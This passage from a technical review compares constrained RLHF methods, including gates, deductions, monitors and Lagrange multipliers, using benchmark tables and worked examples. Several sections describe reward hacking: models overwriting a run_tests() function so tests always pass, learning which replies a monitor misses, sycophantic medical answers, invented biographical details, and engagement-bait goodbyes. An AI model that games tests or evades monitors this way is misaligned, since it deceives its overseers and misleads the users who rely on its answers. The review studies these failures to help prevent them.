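|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 13.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user prompts) | 18.8 | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 75 | 79 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| MATH | 44 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| HumanEval (coding), no examples in the prompt | 15 | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
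| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| MBPP (coding), no examples | 51 | 49 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 | 51 |
| MBPP, four examples | 57 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
| Safety violations (lower is better) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| False refusals (lower is better) | 16 | 17 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

CRPG and CRRAFT significantly outperform DPO and PPO in most rows of the table, but not on every benchmark, as Xu and colleagues claim. CRRAFT trails PPO by four points on MBPP with four examples, and CRPG has the most safety violations of any model in the table. The abstract reports a 7.4-point gain over PPO on AlpacaEval, but the gains calculated from the scores are 1.1 points for CRPG and 18.4 for CRRAFT.

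The last two rows suggest that using the judges did not resolve the conflict between answering and refusing. CRPG cut false refusals from 16 to 4 per cent, but violations on adversarial prompts rose from 3 to 5 per cent. With CODPO, false refusals rose and violations fell. The trade-off differed between optimisers, much as it would between penalty weights.

### What happened to PPO's coding

PPO's score of 0.6 per cent on HumanEval is one problem out of 164, which Xu and colleagues call severe reward hacking. But the same model solved 66 per cent with four worked examples in the prompt, so it could still program. The warm-up model already had a similar gap, scoring 15 per cent without examples and 70 per cent with them. A likely explanation is that PPO trained the model to present its code in a way the scoring program could not read, and that the examples corrected this. Xu and colleagues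 publish none of PPO's coding replies, so it's hard to be sure. If this explanation is right, the coding judge helped at least partly by enforcing a format, since it fails any reply it can't extract code from.

An ablation supports the claim that the judges prevented the collapse. Xu and colleagues reran CRPG with all judges removed and everything else unchanged. Scores on the two coding benchmarks without examples dropped sharply after 180 steps, as they had under PPO. Scores on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, still rose, but less than with the judges.

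The run without judges still had separate tasks, a reward between 0 and 1 and a limit on drift, but these did not prevent its failure. So for coding, the judges mattered more than the separation of tasks. It is unclear whether the judges had to be gates, because they also brought in unit tests and stored answers, which the PPO run never used. Xu and colleagues do not report a fairer test that gives PPO the judges' verdicts as a weighted bonus, or one that keeps the judges but merges the tasks.

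The ablation also covers only maths and coding. In chat, CRRAFT beat CRPG by 17 points on AlpacaEval with the same prompts, reward models and judges, so much of the gain there probably comes from the choice of optimiser.

### Separate tasks without a gate

A later experiment at Meta suggests that separating tasks does little to counter a flawed reward that has no gate. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept CGPO's separate tasks and the CRRAFT optimiser, but added a reward model that predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot will react to a reply with a heart. This signal is similar to the thumbs-up clicks behind the sycophantic GPT-4o. Helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight on hearts varied.

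| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions from users | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the model with a weight of 0.1.

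Han and colleagues found that testing several weights was an effective way to limit the problem, and they saw no repetitive goodbyes at a weight of 0.1. However, more than half of the total rise in "bye" had already happened at that weight. They propose optimizing for hearts only where the helpfulness score is high, which would gate the heart reward, but they left this to future work.

CGPO's own engagement results could hide a similar fault. Engagement rose from 59 to 81 per cent under both PPO and CRPG, but the predictor that scored engagement also made the choices used to train the engagement reward model.

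### When a judge is wrong

Failing some good replies is often tolerable. For instance, the maths judge rejects right answers in the wrong format, and Xu and colleagues accept this because it teaches the model to follow the format. But more good replies fail when each must pass several judges. If three judges each independently fail 5 per cent of good replies, about 14 per cent of good replies will fail at least one.

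Wrongly passed replies are more dangerous, because training reinforces the ones with the highest rewards. The factuality judge is instructed to check only whether the reply contains the stored fact. A reply that names the right president and then invents his biography would pass. The judge also applies only to quiz questions with stored answers, so it doesn't catch false claims in ordinary chat. *MetaRubric* (2026) includes a useful test for this type of error, which removes the evidence a criterion requires from a reply and checks whether the judge still gives credit.

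The refusal judge has a different weakness. It sees the reply but not the prompt, so it relies on the earlier sorting of prompts into tasks. If a request for bomb-making instructions is wrongly sorted into general chat, a refusal fails and a helpful answer passes unless another judge fails it, which can train the model to comply with harmful requests.

### When few replies pass

If the policy solves a hard problem 5 per cent of the time, four samples will all fail 81 per cent of the time, and sixteen samples 44 per cent of the time. When every sample fails, CODPO skips the prompt. CRRAFT imitates the baseline reply if that passes the judges, and otherwise skips the prompt too. CRPG makes all the failed samples less likely, because each has a reward of zero and the average over the whole batch is usually higher, but it has no right answer to reinforce.

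A better starting point makes passes more common, which may be one reason the warm-up helped. When Xu and colleagues started CRPG directly from the supervised model, it ended with lower scores on every benchmark they tracked except GSM8K. Runs that began after more DPO training, from the 14,000-step model, started with higher scores but finished no higher, and several scores, including helpfulness and MATH, declined late in training. Xu and colleagues suspect that long DPO training leaves the model with too narrow a range of replies to explore. Sahoo and colleagues had a similar worry about cautious DPO, although in Xu and colleagues' runs the difference was the length of training.

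### What the judges cost

Xu and colleagues call their judges cost-efficient but give no running times. Matching text against rules takes almost no computation, and running unit tests usually takes little. A language-model judge has to process every reply in its task, though it only compares the probabilities of two words and doesn't write an explanation. The factuality judge is as large as the policy. Han and colleagues needed 256 H100 chips for one to two days per round of training, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 chip-hours, but they don't report how much of that each component used.

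*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) shows more clearly how much hardware a judge may need. Its judge occupied four of a machine's eight chips, while the other four trained policies of up to seven billion parameters. The method averages the judge's pass or fail verdicts instead of using them as gates, but a gate would need the same hardware.

CGPO also requires developers to choose many settings. Each of the five tasks has a KL limit, a number of samples, a batch size and a weight, which makes twenty numbers, not counting the judges. Xu and colleagues say that CGPO avoids extensive tuning, which is fair for multipliers, but they do not report how they chose these twenty numbers.

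### Gates in later training recipes

A gate can save computation if the test that needs the least computation comes first. *Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes checking format before grading the answer. A reply without the required tags and answer format scores zero and isn't graded further. A correctly formatted reply gets 0.1 and is then graded. On a problem that the model can't solve, that 0.1 still favours correctly formatted wrong answers over badly formatted ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a model that learned to earn the format points without solving the problem, and recommends rewarding format only when the answer is right.

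*Aryabhata 2* (2026) multiplies an accuracy score by a format score. Its developers first rewarded accuracy alone, but the model often stopped at the correct answer without explaining enough for a student to follow. They then added the format score, which is based on the explanation's length and its proportion to the reasoning. With a format score of 0.4, a correct answer earns 0.4, while a wrong answer earns nothing regardless of its format score. Because the format score depends on character counts, padding the explanation might raise it.

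In these recipes a checker supplies the main reward, whereas CGPO uses checkers to screen replies for a learned reward model. Several CGPO researchers used the same approach as these recipes for maths in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They trained Llama models to solve problems and check their own solutions, with a reward of 1 for each correct solution or verdict and 0 for each wrong one. If correctness is all that matters, a reward model mostly adds errors, but it is still useful for choosing between two correct answers when one is easier to read.

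Rubric-based training also uses gates. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a reply fails one essential criterion, only partly meets two, contains a repetition loop or mixes languages. *CARE* (2026) does the same if a reply fails any anti-hacking check. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives credit for a group of criteria only if a reply meets all of them, but it still combines the groups in a weighted sum. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) trains models to write small web applications and grades each one against a rubric only if its code runs properly and has no more than minor faults.

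Other developers still use a penalty weight for open-ended replies. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a final stage of RLHF that uses a reward model's raw score with a linear penalty on length. Training on an unfiltered set of 112,052 chat prompts noticeably damaged the model's other abilities, especially coding. The developers then filtered the prompts down to 75,815 but put no gate on the replies.

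## Failing replies: mark them down or leave them out

When a reply fails a gate, training can give it a low score or leave it out of the update. CGPO has variants that do each.

Suppose a user asks for a product description of at most 50 words, and the policy writes four drafts. The reward model gives the highest score, 0.9, to a draft that is too long. The other three are within the limit and score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The table shows each draft's advantage, which is its score minus the group mean.

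| Treatment | Too long (0.9) | Second (0.6) | Third (0.5) | Fourth (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.30 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Bonus of 0.2 for compliance | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Failing draft scored 0 | −0.375 | +0.225 | +0.125 | +0.025 |
| Failing draft dropped | – | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

Even with the bonus, training still favours the draft that breaks the limit. The bonus would have to exceed 0.4 to push that draft below the mean, and this threshold would be different for the next group. As in the bridge example, scoring the failing draft at zero also lifts the weakest of the other drafts, while dropping it means training doesn't penalise the failure.

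### A deduction sized to the group

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLMR*, work out how large a deduction each group needs. They train models for creative writing with GRPO, using a reward model for literary quality and a checker for the requirements in the prompt, such as a word limit or a format. Every draft that fails the checker loses the same amount. For n drafts, of which k fail, it is at least

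deduction = (n × m + n × γ − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

where m is the highest score among the failing drafts and γ is a margin, usually 0.5. The formula comes from asking how far the best failing draft has to fall. A deduction lowers that draft by the full amount and the group mean by k/n of it, so the draft loses only (n − k)/n of the deduction relative to the mean. To end up γ below the mean, it has to lose its present lead plus γ.

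In an example from Liao and colleagues, two drafts score 8 and one scores 3, and one of the 8s breaks a requirement. With γ = 1, the deduction is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The failing draft drops to 4, the mean becomes 5, and the advantages are +3 for the good draft, −1 for the failing one and −2 for the dull but compliant one. The method guarantees that a failing draft scores below the mean, but it can still score above a compliant one.

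A small deduction has an advantage over a score of zero because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. A zero far below the other scores widens the spread, so differences in quality count for less. In the group of four product descriptions, the second and fourth drafts end up 0.9 apart after the division if the failing draft scores zero, and 2.6 apart if a deduction puts it 0.05 below the mean. The deduction therefore pushes the model more strongly toward the better compliant draft, but less strongly away from the failing one.

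If every draft fails, n equals k and the formula is undefined. Liao and colleagues leave out these groups, along with any whose scores are all very high or all very low, and draw new prompts.

The gate in *RLMR* checks only whether a draft follows the instructions, and the score measures quality, so the gate doesn't set a quality floor. A draft that meets every stated requirement keeps its high score even if the reward model overrates it. The same arithmetic would work with a test for readable text, but the experiments don't include one.

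### Results against fixed weights

Liao and colleagues trained the quality model on 200,000 human comparisons. The checker is Qwen2.5-72B, which lists the requirements in a prompt and passes a draft only if the draft meets all of them. They trained the policies on 8,739 writing prompts. In the fixed-weight baseline, the reward is the plain average of the quality score and the checker's verdict, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

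The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B. Claude models judged the outputs on both writing benchmarks. WriteEval measures how often an output beats a reference answer, which human experts chose from answers by six strong models.

| Training | WritingBench score | WriteEval wins | ComplexBench (instructions) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Quality score only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
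| Checker only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Fixed weights | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR without the group filter | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Training on either reward alone made replies worse in ways that reward didn't measure. With only the quality score, replies averaged more than 1,400 tokens, which presumably broke many length limits. With only the checker, the writing got worse, much as it did with the IFTrain checker.

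RLMR beat fixed weights on all four benchmarks, but only part of the gain came from the deduction. On WritingBench, the deduction added 0.21 points and the group filter another 0.59. On the instruction benchmarks, most of the improvement appeared without the filter. Across the four models tested, RLMR did better than fixed weights in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was ComplexBench with a small DeepSeek model, where RLMR scored 52.35 per cent and fixed weights scored 53.91 per cent.

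The fixed weights in this comparison were already strict. Averaging the two scores has the same effect as a compliance bonus of 1, which in the group of product descriptions would give the overlong draft an advantage well below zero. But fixed weights can still reward a failing draft when few drafts comply. If only one of sixteen passes and the average quality is 0.6, a failing draft with a quality of 0.9 has a combined score of 0.45, above the group mean of about 0.33, so training reinforces it. RLMR prevents this by increasing its deduction as the share of failures grows.

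The evidence from human readers is weaker. On 200 WriteEval prompts, people preferred RLMR's text in 45.5 per cent of comparisons with the quality-only model and 33.5 per cent of those with the fixed-weight model. The rest were ties or losses. Liao and colleagues also cite a win rate of 72.75 per cent in their abstract, but it matches neither figure and they don't explain it.

### When the checker makes mistakes

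RLMR's guarantee is about the checker's verdict, which may be wrong. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies what happens when training uses imperfect verdicts. The checker in this paper is called a monitor and is meant to flag replies that exploit a loophole in the reward.

In their main task, Qwen3-4B writes solutions to medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, of which it solves about 20 per cent at the start. A reply earns 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes the tests. The prompt includes the name of the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(). If the reply defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real tests, and the model can write it to accept any solution. Without a monitor, all ten training runs ended in reward hacking, which Wong and colleagues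 define as producing more hacks than correct solutions.

The two main treatments compared are a penalty and screening. The penalty subtracts a fixed amount, normally 3.0, from the score of every flagged reply. Screening removes flagged replies from the group before GRPO computes the mean and spread of the scores, so they contribute nothing to the reward update, although the KL penalty still applies to them.

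For example, a group of sixteen replies to a hard problem might contain eight that overwrite the tests and eight that are honest but wrong. The monitor catches seven of the eight hacks. The advantages below are again differences from the mean.

| Treatment | Each caught hack | The missed hack | Each honest wrong answer | Sum over all hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 | −0.19 | +2.81 | −0.19 | +1.5 |
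| Penalty of 6 | −1.88 | +4.13 | +1.13 | −9.0 |
| Screening | None | +2.67 | −0.33 | +2.7 |

The smaller penalty only takes back what the caught hacks gained, so they score the same as honest failures, and the missed hack still makes hacking earn more reward overall. The larger penalty outweighs the missed hack's gain. Screening can't do that at any setting, because a caught hack never offsets that gain.

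Whether a penalty is large enough also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that gives the wrong verdict at random 10 per cent of the time, a hack earns 0.8 on average. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt with a 35 per cent chance of success earns about 1.25 after deductions for false alarms. At a 20 per cent chance of success, the two earn the same, and below that hacking earns more. If the monitor is right only 70 per cent of the time, the break-even point rises to 60 per cent. Doubling the penalty brings it back down to 20 per cent.

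This makes hard problems riskier than easy ones. When Wong and colleagues switched to a problem set where the model could already solve 49 per cent of the problems, only 60 per cent of the unmonitored runs ended in hacking.

They tested simulated monitors, made by reversing true labels at random, and two real ones. The real monitors were a probe, which is a small network that reads the policy's internal activations, and a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B. Under a standard penalty, most runs with either real monitor still ended in hacking. The simulated monitors with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy did at least as well as the real ones, even though the judge had been right 86 per cent of the time before training. A policy can learn which replies a real monitor tends to miss, but it can't do this with a simulated monitor because the errors are random.

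A judge's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to the final result. Another judge, GLM 5.1, was right 85 per cent of the time before training, yet the models trained with it solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

### What false alarms cost

A false alarm does more harm under a penalty than under screening. If the checker had wrongly failed the best product description, scoring it zero would have changed its advantage from +0.30 to −0.375, while dropping it would only have removed the +0.30.

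Early results from the coding task fit this. In experiments from December 2025, with three runs per setting, the share of problems solved was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with a penalty at the same monitor accuracy. But hacking rose above 20 per cent in four of the screening runs and one of the penalty runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), which adds a medical task, reports that the best interventions matched the task performance of training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking.

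Screening looked less safe in the later experiments, which used ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps. Hacking took over in four of ten runs even when the monitor made no mistakes.

### Screening with a perfect monitor

The explanation is that the monitor flagged a reply as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and its solution was also wrong. Some replies overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, and these stayed in the group with full marks.

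In a group of four replies, one solves the problem and overwrites the tests, one solves it without changing the tests, one overwrites the tests to hide a wrong solution, and one is wrong but leaves the tests unchanged. The first two score 3.5 and the last scores 0.5.

| Treatment | Solved, tests overwritten | Solved honestly | Hack | Honestly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | +1.0 | +1.0 | None | −2.0 |
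| Penalty of 3 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Under screening, the two replies that overwrite the tests have a combined advantage of +1, and the two honest ones −1. Screening removes the bad outcomes of overwriting but keeps those of honest work, so overwriting scores better. With the penalty, the two pairs score equally. Wong and colleagues observed a corresponding pattern in training. Replies that overwrote the tests without counting as hacks became the majority of those left in, and hacking followed. Their remedy is to combine screening with a monitor that flags too much, so that it also removes most of these attempts.

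The same problem can arise with text. A gate that drops only garbled summaries would keep readable ones that string together a few too many key words, and training could gradually move towards garbled ones.

Leaving failing replies out seems to work better than penalising them if it's done before the model learns to hack. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares penalising hacks during reward training with removing all hacking examples from the data used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B beforehand. With the cleaned data, hacking stayed near zero throughout reward training. Penalties brought it below 20 per cent, and larger penalties worked better. Both approaches preserved performance on the real task. However, filtering the fine-tuning data can't remove hacks that the model discovers later.

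### How penalties can reward empty replies

In the group of sixteen, the penalty of 6 also gave each honest wrong answer an advantage of +1.13, because the penalties lowered the group's mean score below the score of those answers. The same can happen with any reply that the monitor doesn't flag, including one with no content.

Wong and colleagues saw training collapse in this way. In 12 of 670 runs, the share of correct solutions fell below half its starting level without any ordinary hacking. Two of those runs gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, and the rest used a monitor. One policy learned to return its input unchanged. Others printed "Hello, world!", left the reply empty, filled it with blank lines, or began a solution that turned into fragments of several languages.

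The monitor had been flagging most replies in a group, often wrongly. Suppose honest but wrong solutions earn 0.5 points for compiling but lose 2 to false alarms, ending up at −1.5. An empty reply gets neither the compiling reward nor the penalty, so it scores 0 and gets a positive advantage. Training then produces more empty replies.

The risk of collapse was highest when the deduction rose in proportion to the monitor's suspicion score, because nearly every reply then lost some reward. With a maximum deduction of 6, twice the reward for a correct solution, 40 per cent of such runs collapsed. Penalties of half the correctness reward were too small to prevent hacking. A developer who relies on penalties therefore has to make them large enough to deter hacking, but not so large that avoiding the monitor affects the reward more than solving the task. A separate test that scores empty or garbled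 replies below any penalised attempt might widen that range.

### Sycophantic doctors and invented biographies

The second task concerns sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o. Qwen3-4B answers patients' questions from an online medical forum. Each question ends with a suggestion from the patient, such as that smoking might strengthen the gums, and the suggestion is right in half the cases. A reply receives a reward of 1.0 if it agrees with a physician's answer and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. A policy that always agreed with the patient could average 0.75, so a small model that often gets the diagnosis wrong can get more reward by agreeing.

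A penalty based on a sycophancy probe did not make replies less sycophantic. At its original threshold, the probe caught only 18 per cent of sycophantic replies in a test set and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others. Wong and colleagues lowered the threshold, which raised these figures to 75 and 48 per cent. They also replaced the hardest questions with easier ones and switched from a penalty to screening. With these changes, the rate of sycophantic replies fell by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of training without the loophole. Accuracy on questions without suggestions fell by only 1.2 points.

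Screening worked well even with a monitor that flagged nearly half of the acceptable replies. A penalty at the same threshold would have marked all of those replies down. But after Wong and colleagues made the judge more sensitive and used easier questions, it worked slightly better with a penalty, and sycophancy fell by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy. These comparisons change several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of screening.

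In the third task, the model writes one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward adds a detail score (the number of checkable claims, up to 15), a correctness score (the share of claims that a Wikipedia extract supports) and a judge's quality score. Detail counts double, and the loophole is just this badly chosen weight.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
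| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Detail counts double | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Same, improved judge with penalty | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Same, improved probe with screening | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

With double weight on detail, the model filled its biographies with invented dates, institutions and awards. An equal-weighted total would not have revealed the problem, since these biographies score 1.46 on it and the much more accurate ones from the run with the improved judge score 1.25. The biographies with invented facts score higher because they gain more in detail than they lose in correctness.

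The penalty suppressed the inventions while screening barely reduced them, but the two methods also used different monitors. The probe caught only about 30 per cent of the hacks that appeared during training. Screening can tolerate many false alarms, as in the medical task, but here it missed many failing replies, and those had the highest rewards.

### Which treatment suits which errors

Penalizing failing replies, or scoring them zero, is better than leaving them out when the monitor rarely flags good replies and the failures would otherwise score well. A penalty can also work when the monitor misses some failures, because the deductions for those it catches offset the rewards for those it misses. The penalty must be large enough that replies with the failure score lower on average than replies without it, even counting the missed ones. For requirements that a program can check, such as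 a word limit, false alarms should be rare, so there is little reason to avoid a penalty.

Screening out flagged replies makes sense when the monitor catches most failures but also flags many good replies. Dropping a good reply wastes a sample, whereas marking it down teaches the policy to avoid good replies. Screening also makes sense for replies the developer can't classify, for instance because the judge returned no verdict. It is a poor choice when the monitor misses many failures or fails to detect milder forms of the same behaviour.

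The share of failing replies also matters. If one reply in sixteen passes, scoring the others at zero strongly reinforces that reply, which is useful if it is good and harmful if it passed because it was empty. Screening out the failures leaves the passing reply alone in its group, where its score equals the mean and its advantage is zero, so the only success has no effect on the policy. When few replies fail, screening loses little data, while scoring failures at zero makes differences in quality count for little under GRPO. RLMR's smaller deduction is a reasonable compromise in that case.

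Developers could also use two thresholds, marking down replies that the monitor flags with confidence and leaving out the doubtful ones. This would limit the harm from false alarms while still penalizing clear failures, but developers would need to recheck the monitor's confidence as the policy changes.

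## Average floors held by adaptive weights

Gates and deductions require judging every reply. If quality only has to hold on average, training can instead measure the mean over a batch and use a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the penalty. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used this method to train a chatbot. Its constraint limits harm rather than text quality, but much of the later work on average constraints for language models builds on it.

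### Separate scores for help and harm

Annotators compared replies to the same prompt and ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled each reply as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm. A detailed answer to "How to become a serial killer" would rank high for helpfulness but low for harmlessness. Annotators agreed more often on the separate rankings (69.0 per cent for helpfulness and 66.5 per cent for harmlessness) than on a single overall ranking (61.7 per cent).

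Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and labels. A score learned from rankings alone has no natural zero. With the labels, training pushes the cost of harmful replies above zero and the cost of safe replies below it, so a cost limit of zero corresponds to the boundary between safe and harmful replies.

Ideally, every reply would have a cost below zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the mean cost instead. The multiplier changes by the rule

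new λ = λ × exp(α × λ × excess)

where the excess is a running average of the cost minus the limit, and α sets the speed. With α = 0.04 and an excess of 2, a multiplier of 1 rises to 1.083, but a multiplier of 0.1 rises only to 0.1008. If the multiplier has dropped while the model was well within its limit, it will be slow to respond when harmful replies return.

### Three rounds and seven fixed weights

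Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B. In each of three rounds, they collected new comparisons, trained new reward and cost models, and ran reinforcement learning. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts to provoke harmful replies from the current model.

| Round | Limit on mean cost | Starting multiplier | Cost model's accuracy at telling safe from harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 95.6% |
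| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 85.9% |

On the evaluation prompts, the share of replies that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than Alpaca-7B. These improvements can't all be attributed to the constraint, because the later rounds also added new prompts and new labels.

To compare Safe RLHF with fixed weights, Dai and colleagues trained models on reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared the models' replies with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

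This is fair evidence that an adaptive weight saves searching, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight would work, because only two of the seven weights fell in the useful range. Theory predicts that some fixed weight should come close when the limit is on the mean.

### From harm to text quality

Dai and colleagues write that their process can extend beyond helpfulness and harmlessness. To set a floor on readability, annotators would rank replies by readability and label each one acceptable or unacceptable. The rest of the method could stay the same.

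A limit on the mean cost would also let low costs offset high ones. Suppose 90 per cent of replies have a cost of −5 and 10 per cent have a cost of +5. The mean is −4, which meets a limit of −3, although one reply in ten is harmful. Scoring cost from 0 to 1 restricts this offsetting because no cost can fall below zero. If the mean cost is then 0.02, at most 4 per cent of replies can have a cost of 0.5 or more.

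A chatbot can also meet both kinds of limit with poor replies. It can keep its harm score low by refusing, and it could keep a readability score high with short stock sentences. The reward has to score such replies low. A helpfulness model would probably do so, but the instruction checker that accepted "China" would not.

### A penalty that acts only on violations

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that multiplier methods guarantee a limit only on average. This objection covers two problems. First, individual replies can violate the limit even when the average reply meets it. Second, the usual proofs apply to the average of all the policies that training passes through, which developers can't deploy when the policies are large networks.

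Their method, CS-RLHF, deals only with the averaging over training. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their own constraint holds in expectation, not for each reply. They maximise

mean reward − λ × max(0, mean cost − limit)

with a fixed λ, so there is no deduction while the mean cost is within the limit. The earlier example with replies A, B and C shows why this helps. The floor on mean quality was 0.6, and an ordinary penalty needed a weight of about 0.74 to meet it exactly.

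| Weight | Mean quality with an ordinary penalty | Mean quality with a penalty on violations only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Below the floor, the two penalties push equally hard. Once the policy reaches the floor, the violation-only penalty disappears and quality rises no further. Any weight above 0.74 therefore gives the right answer, so the developer doesn't need to know the exact value.

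Pandit and colleagues also prove a bound that requires no knowledge of the right multiplier. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, they state that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε as long as

λ ≥ R_max / ε

Even after the deduction, the best penalised policy must score at least as well as the best policy that respects the limit, so the deduction can't exceed the reward gained by breaking the limit. That gain is at most R_max if rewards start at zero. But if rewards can be as low as −R_max, the gain can reach 2 × R_max, so the bound seems to need twice the stated weight.

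Either way, the required weight is large. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, the stated bound requires λ = 1,000. Pandit and colleagues instead use a "fixed moderate λ", which they chose by trying several values, and their algorithm doesn't use R_max. The bound's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the models they trained. A moderate weight may still be enough, because it only has to exceed the right multiplier, as in the table.

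A very large weight would also be hard to train with. When the measured mean is near the limit, noise would keep switching the penalty on and off, and with λ = 1,000 each switch would change the update drastically, whereas a multiplier changes more gradually.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF beat Safe RLHF about 54 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 59 per cent on harmlessness, counting each tie as half a win. These results don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because CS-RLHF also uses a new cost model, a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled replies.

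The new cost model may well explain more of the gain. Pandit and colleagues ran both cost models on 1,000 replies written by Safe RLHF. The old one passed 94, and human experts confirmed 86 of those as safe. The new one passed 786, and the experts confirmed 714. The old model had therefore rejected at least 628 safe replies, often apparently because they contained words such as "dangerous" or "unethical". Such false alarms would cause a multiplier to increase the penalty even if the policy was behaving well.

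Their other explanation for the old model's errors is less convincing. They argue that five replies give ten pairwise rankings but only five safety labels, so the rankings outweigh the labels. But in the loss function that Dai and colleagues published, each pair also contributes the labels of both replies, so five replies give ten ranking terms and twenty label terms.

### Leaving room for sampling error

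Even with an accurate cost model, a measured mean can meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this in two steps. During training, their method, HC-RLHF, requires

mean cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ limit

where K depends on the desired confidence and the number of samples. The trained model then takes a test on prompts set aside beforehand. It passes only if a statistical upper bound on its mean cost is within the limit. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

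The same test works for a quality floor, with a lower bound in place of the upper one. In the example with A, B and C, quality varies a lot between replies, with a standard deviation of 0.44. At 90 per cent confidence with 400 test replies, a model would need a measured mean of about 0.63 to pass a floor of 0.60. With 4,000 replies, 0.61 would be enough.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a model over the limit is at most a level the developer chooses. They set that level to 10 per cent and ran 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, none of which returned such a model. This result barely supports the guarantee, since a true failure rate of 9.5 per cent would produce no failures in 30 trials about one time in twenty. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject a bad model.

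They also tightened the limit step by step, with one run per setting on Llama3.2-3B.

| Limit on mean cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Missed | Missed |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

Training towards a target stricter than the limit evidently helps when the limit is demanding. A developer might get a similar result from Safe RLHF by training towards −14 when −12 is required, but would have to guess the margin.

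Surprisingly, the extra caution did not seem to reduce helpfulness. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's reply more helpful on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30. A stricter limit can't raise the best achievable reward, net of the KL penalty, because every policy that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one. The Safe RLHF run therefore probably stopped short of its best policy, or GPT-4's judgments reflected something that the reward model didn't measure.

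The guarantee covers only the mean cost, as scored by the cost model, on prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues also trained the cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels. A cost of zero in their model therefore doesn't separate safe replies from harmful ones, so even a precise guarantee is little help in estimating how many replies are harmful.

A constraint can also cover more than the mean. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports that a later method, RAD, constrains the distribution of costs. Such constraints can limit how many replies are very bad.

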